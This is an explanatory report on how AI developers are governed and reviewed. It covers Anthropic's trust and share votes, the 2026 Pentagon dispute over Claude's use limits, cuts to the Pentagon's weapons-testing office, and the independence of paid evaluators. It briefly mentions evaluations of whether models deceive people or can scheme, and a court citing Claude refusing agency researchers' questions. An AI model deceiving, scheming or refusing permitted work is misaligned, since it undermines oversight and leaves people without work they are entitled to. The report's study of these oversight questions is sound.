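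Any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control it alone. If the founders can't form a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that a 450-day transition would follow. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors that the trust does not choose, while the trust would keep its majority.

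### Who can amend or end the trust?

In 2023, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, as a critical blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out. Lawyers who had worked on the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power protected stockholders from the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

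A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring about the company's charter. It concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the Class T stock existed, and that only the trust could decide to convert that stock. But this protected the stock rather than the trust that held it, so stockholders who could rewrite the trust's own rules might be able to limit its power without changing the stock.

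The 2023 majorities applied to a private company with different shares, and they don't carry over to the listed one. Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which vote on a list of specified protections. If he is right, neither the founders nor outside investors can overrule the trust alone. Most coverage of the prospectus leaves out the size of the employee vote required. This matters because the founders could persuade half the staff much more easily than nearly all of them.

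Delaware law may add another obstacle, because it normally requires a company's directors to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trust could remove directors who supported abolishing it, if it learned of the plan in time. These protections would not help if the founders and employees could change the trust's rules without amending the charter.

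The power to overrule the trust therefore seems to have moved from investors to insiders, many of whom own shares. This may make the trust safer, because founders who wanted to weaken it would have to persuade employees who might care more about safety. But OpenAI's employees did the most to defeat its board in 2023, shortly before they expected to sell shares. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave in the same way, and they also have a formal vote.

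### One blocked release under both structures

Suppose a safety team finds that a finished model needs six more months of work, but the company's investors want to sell it now.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can delay the release?** | The chief executive, the Group's board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The chief executive or the board; the trust can advise |
| **Who can dismiss the person who delayed it?** | The chief executive can dismiss staff; the Foundation can remove the Group's directors | The chief executive can dismiss staff; the trust can remove its four directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three |
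| **Who can change the rule?** | Management and the board can change the safety framework; Delaware's attorney general must have notice of significant governance changes | Management and the board can change the safety policy; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| **Who can cut the money?** | New investors, computing suppliers and customers | Partners with conditional financing, computing suppliers and customers; public shareholders can only sell their shares |

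OpenAI's safety committee could block this model, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them. Appointing and briefing new directors would be hard if the launch were two weeks away. But the trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, so they may be more willing to oppose the business than OpenAI's Foundation board, which shares most of its members with OpenAI Group. Neither the trust nor the Foundation chooses the employees who would write the safety finding.

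The two companies also answer to different outsiders if they break their rules. OpenAI made promises to public officials, who can investigate and sue. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. For a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue to enforce the duty unless they own that much stock. The duty is also loose, because courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it.

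Anthropic's prospectus makes cautious decisions somewhat easier for directors to defend. It warns that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to claim that a delay surprised them.

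### Suppliers without votes

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in shares without votes on general matters, so their influence is more likely to come from contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If it does, delaying a release could reduce Anthropic's funding as well as its sales, even if no one at Google objects to the delay.

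The listing made Anthropic less dependent on that money. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it. The half already paid no longer depends on Anthropic meeting any conditions. The chipmaker AMD also paid $2.5 billion early, out of an investment of up to $5 billion that had depended on the delivery and use of its chips. Zinner notes that the suppliers' having these contractual rights doesn't show that any of them has used them to pressure Anthropic.

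Anthropic could probably afford a six-month delay. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to net about $117 billion from the share sale, according to Zinner. The total of about $248 billion is more than three times the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Anthropic's longer commitments give it less flexibility. They came to $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it had promised to spend more than thirteen years' revenue at that rate. It can keep those promises only if its sales grow very quickly, which will probably require new models. The executives who signed these contracts will therefore have a reason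 to release models on time even if no supplier mentions a launch date.

### When founders have the votes and the shares

Other leading developers do less to separate control from ownership. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind outright. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that SpaceX now owns xAI. Elon Musk controls SpaceX. None of these companies has a separate body that can appoint most of its directors against the controlling owner's wishes.

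The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued for protecting a cautious company from its shareholders in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it takes costly precautions and $110 if it doesn't. A buyer who plans to drop the precautions can offer $105. Small shareholders may prefer a careful company, but each knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". A *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applies the idea to AI companies.

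Anthropic's structure blocks this kind of takeover, because someone who bought every ordinary share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. It doesn't stop a similar process among employees, who may each want the company to be careful but reason that one more signature on a letter, or one more resignation, won't decide what happens.

The founders' control protects safety only if they want to be more careful than other shareholders. They have a lot of money at stake. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they would together hold about 1.67 billion shares after the listing, including options, worth about $139 billion at the offer price of $83. That is about 9% of a company valued at roughly $1.5 trillion, but their special share and ordinary shares together give them about 61% of the general vote.

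A large stake doesn't by itself make a founder more reckless than other shareholders. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction $f$ of the company. In the earlier model, a company that counts only its own losses ships early when the cost of delay, $D$, exceeds $spH$, its share of the expected harm that more testing would prevent. Let $m$ be the amount of her own money the founder would give up to prevent one dollar of harm to the world. She releases the model early if

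$$fD > f s p H + m p H \quad\text{or}\quad D > \left(s + \frac{m}{f}\right) p H$$

If she cares only about money, $m$ is zero and the size of her stake doesn't affect her choice. A bigger stake raises her loss from a disaster and her loss from a delay in the same proportion, so she makes the same choice as any other shareholder. If she also cares about the harm, a smaller stake makes her more cautious, because a delay costs her less money.

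In the earlier example, a delay cost $100 million and prevented $500 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $50 million. Someone who owned 1.3% of the company, about as much as each Anthropic founder, would lose $1.3 million from the delay and save $650,000 through the lower risk to the company, for a net loss of $650,000. She would therefore wait if preventing the harm was worth more than that to her. If she had already given away 80% of her shares, as each founder has pledged to do, her net loss would be $130,000. These are small sums for a billionaire, which supports the view that founders with secure votes can afford to be careful.

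A founder's pledge to give shares away is weaker protection than a completed gift. A founder who still holds the shares may worry about their price, because a fall would leave less money for charity. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, each founder's stake would lose about $1 billion, including $800 million promised to charity. Founders may also believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals. They could then release a model early out of concern for the public, and nobody with fewer votes could correct them if they were wrong.

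At Meta, founder control worked against outside pressure for safety. The Straits Times reports that the company pushed back for years when activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Zuckerberg's voting majority let him ignore the shareholders' proposals, though passing them might not have prevented the harm, since such proposals are often only advisory.

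Outside investors may have a stronger financial reason than founders to avoid a disaster. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the law professor Madison Condon argues that investors who own shares in most large companies can gain if one company stops harming the others. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a cyberattack by an AI model costs the developer $50 billion and other companies $500 billion. The fund loses $5.5 billion. A founder with 1% of the developer and no other shares loses only $500 million. If both would lose the same amount from a delay, the fund has a much stronger reason to wait. It could act on this only if its managers recognised the danger before the release, and at Anthropic their votes would not have been enough to stop it.

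## What changes when the sponsor is a government?

A government can buy from an AI developer, regulate it and pay the people who test its models, all at the same time. An investor who loses an argument with a company can withhold money, but a government can also stop its agencies and contractors from dealing with the company, or use emergency law to make it supply them. In early 2026 the US government did the first and threatened the second in a dispute with Anthropic over two limits on the use of its models.

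In principle, a government should be a more careful sponsor than an investor. In the earlier model, a sponsor releases too soon because it bears only a share of the harm, whereas a government answers to most of the people a disaster in its country would hurt. But officials who expect a military rival to get the same technology may also see delay as a danger to the country, which gives them more reason not to wait. Much of the evidence for that judgement is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sound.

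### Two limits on the use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person deciding. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to prevent a prohibited use.

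In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

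WFMD, a local radio station, reported that the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who should decide. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

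There is a good case for this view, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers and soldiers could die if a commander had to consult a supplier during an operation. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic proposed something close to this in December 2025, when it offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. But these concerns are mostly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument also doesn't address his point about reliability, which is that a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do safely.

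### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never let one hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

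Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

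More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the figure. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the $100 million a year that the Pentagon agreement could have paid. A government's leverage over a company can therefore be much greater than the size of its contract suggests.

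Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Whether OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon depends on whether they go further than existing law, and on who interprets them.

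### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had misused the law on sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but orders that covered every agency, as well as private companies' business with each other, were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power".

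Lin also found no support for the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter the model afterwards. By the summer, the government had dropped that claim and was arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

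Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Lin had given a similar incident little weight because the agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

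On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. In the meantime, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider boycott.

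### From limits on use to limits on release

The dispute was about how a customer could use models Anthropic had already supplied. The case is evidence of customer pressure, but because no reviewer had objected to a release, it is only indirect evidence of how a government might treat a safety sign-off.

The appeals court's reasoning could still affect how companies build models. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and the majority accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic made no further changes to the model. A company that wants military contracts may therefore train its models to refuse less, before any reviewer assesses them. A separate version for the military would limit this effect, and Anthropic already supplies one, Claude Gov.

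The punishment may also discourage other companies from resisting. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment could chill professional debate about the risks of AI. But a developer also has some leverage if the government badly wants its model. Anthropic held out, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. The courts had already suspended much of the punishment by then, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the full boycott.

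### The Pentagon's own weapons testers

The Pentagon also reviews its own weapons, and what happened to those reviewers in 2025 bears more directly on safety sign-offs. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals including M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Its director reports to the defence secretary and Congress, not to the military service buying the weapon.

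The office's director must approve the test plan for a major weapon, including its projected funding, and must report whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective. CBS News describes the office's sign-off as a legal requirement before full production, but the Pentagon can still start production after an unfavourable report.

The service buying a weapon generally pays for its tests, but the office that oversees those tests has its own budget. A weapons programme therefore has a reason to argue for cheaper tests but cannot cut the staff who check its work. The defence secretary, who is responsible for both the weapons and the office, can cut those staff.

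Hegseth did so in May 2025 with a memo that reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get good weapons to troops quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

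Counts of the office's original staff vary, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress put the budget cut at almost 80% and complained that the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify the changes.

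The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff had to take on more weapons programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

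The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, though some left oversight because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. GAO's table of civilian posts by unit gives a lower starting total of 89, which fell to 30 in June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. By those figures, there were about three programmes per post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and just under four by January. Staffing levels differed widely between units, with the cyber team back to nine of its ten posts by January and the land warfare team at five of its original nineteen.

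Much of GAO's evidence came from the office's staff, who have an interest in a bigger office. They warned that troops were more likely to get weapons with undocumented faults, but GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that testing had missed because of the cuts. Finding one so soon would be hard because the most important faults are those nobody tested for.

Staff also feared that the services could avoid some tests by choosing a faster route for developing weapons, the middle tier of acquisition. According to Warren's office, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the testing office to oversee them.

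Hegseth left the office's legal duties and its line to Congress in place, but its real authority probably fell because it had fewer people to find out what was wrong with a weapon. Congress responded with a law requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress can cite this law, but the secretary is still the first to judge how much is enough.

Congress has also had trouble finding out what the cuts did. It ordered the office to report on their effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not reported by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, Warren's office wrote. Their removal makes it harder for the public to compare the office's findings before and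 after the cuts.

### Government evaluators of AI

Britain and the United States also have public bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Ministers decide what the British institute gets from the ministry's budget. Congress approves the Commerce Department's spending, and the department's leaders influence how much of it goes to CAISI.

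This money makes the evaluators financially independent of the companies whose models they test, but not of politicians. Both began as safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2025 their governments renamed them and changed their priorities. Britain's technology secretary said in February that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary also told CAISI to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Governments may reasonably set priorities for public bodies, and both evaluators kept testing for some of the most serious dangers. But neither change needed a new law, so a later minister could narrow the work again without one.

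Neither government gave its evaluator the power to block a release. Both evaluators depend on developers agreeing to let them test models before launch, and the British institute has said that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. An evaluator can warn a company about a dangerous model, but the company decides whether to fix it, delay it or release it anyway. A company may be more willing to share an unfinished model with an evaluator that can't ban it. But the company can also withdraw access, which gives the evaluator a reason not to offend it.

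An evaluator's finding could also be awkward for its own government. If CAISI found a serious danger in a model that the Pentagon was eager to use, its staff would have to report it through the Commerce Department, whose leaders serve the same president as the defence secretary. A president's dispute with one company can quickly affect that department. After Trump's order against Anthropic, several Commerce offices removed the company's products from their systems, though this doesn't show that anyone interfered with a safety test.

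The Pentagon's test office had legal duties, so GAO could measure the effect of the cuts against them. But when the two governments created their AI evaluators, no comparable law set out which models the evaluators had to test. A minister could halve the staff of either one without breaking a rule about how many models it must examine.

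## Can an outside reviewer be independent if the reviewed company pays?

An outside reviewer can probably be independent of a company that pays for the review, as long as the company doesn't choose the reviewer, set the fee or decide who gets the next contract. The company does all three under the usual client-pays model, which financial auditors, credit-rating agencies and many product certifiers follow. AI evaluators often also depend on developers for access to models, and they may need that access even more than the fees. The best evidence that another arrangement can work comes from pollution audits of Indian factories.

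### The price of an honest report

Suppose a reviewer finds that a client's AI model is dangerous. The client pays $2 million a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, so the contract is worth $10 million. An adverse report has a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $5 million. If the reviewer passes the model instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose the false pass and cost the reviewer a $20 million penalty, an expected loss of $1 million. A reviewer who cared only about money would pass the model, because the expected loss is $4 million smaller.

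These figures are invented, but the general rule is that a false pass pays when

$$cR > dF$$

Here $c$ is the chance that an adverse report loses the client, $R$ is the income at stake, $d$ is the chance that someone detects a false pass, and $F$ is the penalty. If a third party assigns the reviewer and the client can't dismiss them, $c$ falls to zero, and so does the left side. Even a small risk of a penalty then favours the honest report. Without assignment, the chance of detection would have to rise from 5% to 25% just to make the two choices equal, or the penalty would have to rise to $100 million, which few AI evaluators could pay.

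$R$ can be much larger than the fee for the review. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so an adverse audit put both at risk. A lenient reviewer may also attract new clients. But investors and customers will ignore a pass from a reviewer known to pass everyone, which gives companies less reason to pay for one. Concern for reputation therefore restrains reviewers, though it didn't protect Enron's shareholders.

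Assignment also doesn't give a reviewer any reason to work hard, so somebody still has to check the work. Suppose testing the model properly costs $1.5 million more than a superficial review. An assigned reviewer on a flat fee would come out at least $500,000 ahead by skimping, since the expected penalty is at most $1 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules seemed strict. Auditors needed certified teams, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could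 lose their certification over a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

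- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

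The researchers deliberately set the fee above the market price. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At the lower price, auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants that still used the old system, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, perhaps because a wide margin would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

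Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose because the new system attracted more honest firms. It also suggests that the extra income alone did not make auditors honest, because a firm with more money could have done better work at all its plants.

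The factories in the new system responded by cutting their average pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

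Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits reduced pollution where factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

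### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because plants in the new system got all four together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would give auditors only a weak reason to be accurate if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

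The evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks, is weaker. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the first year. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, probably because they realised that someone might check those too.

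Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had helped fund the study. J-PAL adds that software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can, and that the factories pay the fixed cost. The companies under review therefore still provide the money but no longer control who gets it or how much. That arrangement would be easy to finance in other industries. However, the experiment used research money, so it does not directly prove that the later version works as well.

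An AI version would be harder to run. A pollutant has a legal limit, and a second laboratory can measure it with the same equipment a week later. AI evaluators often disagree about which tests to use, and a second team can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms also worked in the study area in the first year. Brundage and colleagues count only a few hundred people working full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI models.

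### Sponsored drug trials

Medical research provides evidence from a field with skilled scientists and published methods. The 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
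|---|---|---|---|
| Result favourable on whether the product works | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first figure implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The result on harms is the closest to a safety review, but it comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference.

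These comparisons can't show that sponsorship caused the favourable results. A company may pay for large trials only when earlier research has convinced it that a drug works, so its trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved was honest. Cochrane still concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks for flawed methods do not explain. Sponsored studies did no worse on most of those checks and did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment.

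The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. This is harder to explain by companies' choice of drugs, because a good drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The gap suggests that some authors described their results too generously, but the finding comes from only six papers.

A sponsor can also get a favorable answer from a well-run study by choosing a question likely to produce one, and a budget holder can do the same by narrowing the scope of a safety review. Medical Xpress (2017) gives the reviewers' list of ways to do this, from framing the question and designing the study to selective reporting and "spin".

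### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators. The mix may differ a lot between organisations. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, has only about 15 to 20 employees, so a single contract could matter a great deal to it.

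METR relies on donations, and its fundraising page, *Why donate?*, presents independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate. But METR also receives model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, acknowledged that this access creates conflicting incentives. Several companies provide it free for METR's general research, even when METR is not evaluating one of their models.

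In the earlier example, $R$ would therefore include the value of access as well as fees. Developers have a fair case for providing free access, since evaluators could otherwise test far less and would need even more money. The conflict would be smaller if the developer had to keep providing access for a fixed period regardless of what the evaluator published.

METR also accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and it keeps these below half of its funding. In financial auditing, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. METR's limit is looser, but it covers the combined donations of many people at several companies, who can't easily act together. Those donors may still own shares that would lose value if METR reported that their employer's new model was dangerous.

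### Depending on philanthropists

Philanthropic funders put a different kind of pressure on evaluators. *Our funding* lists the larger donations to Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Such a funder doesn't sell the model being tested, so it loses no revenue from a bad result. But an organisation that depends on one funder may have to close if that funder's priorities change.

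A funder that worries about AI catastrophes may also find an alarming result more interesting than a reassuring one. Over several years, this could lead an evaluator to search harder for the dangers its funder cares about, just as working for a commercial client could make it less thorough. The size of Coefficient Giving's grants doesn't show that it has influenced any finding. An evaluator could reduce the risk by raising money from funders who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and by committing to publish both alarming and reassuring results.

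### Scope, deadlines and the right to publish

AI companies usually hire or invite evaluators under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, which gives the companies much of their influence over scope and timing. Some companies don't disclose who tested their models. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing but, according to Brundage and colleagues, doesn't name the testers.

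Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. Brundage and colleagues also describe practical problems that shorten the useful time. Developers may allow too few queries per hour, substitute a weaker version of the model when their computers are busy, or update the model halfway through and so invalidate the earlier results. The evaluator may be unable to tell that this has happened. These problems can arise without bad faith, but each makes the evaluator less likely to find anything.

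An outside reviewer's right to publish can matter as much as its right to test. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. Some control is reasonable because a report could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, but a company could also use it to remove evidence for an unwelcome conclusion.

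A group of evaluators that includes METR founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and issued a common standard, AEF-1. It requires that payment not depend on the results, that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and that they be free to choose their methods. These terms would prevent a company from paying only for a pass, but the company could still choose a different evaluator next time, which is the first term in the example.

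### What reviewers can find from published documents

Some reviewers avoid having to accept the developer's terms by using only what it has published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people from outside Google DeepMind examined one of the company's safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

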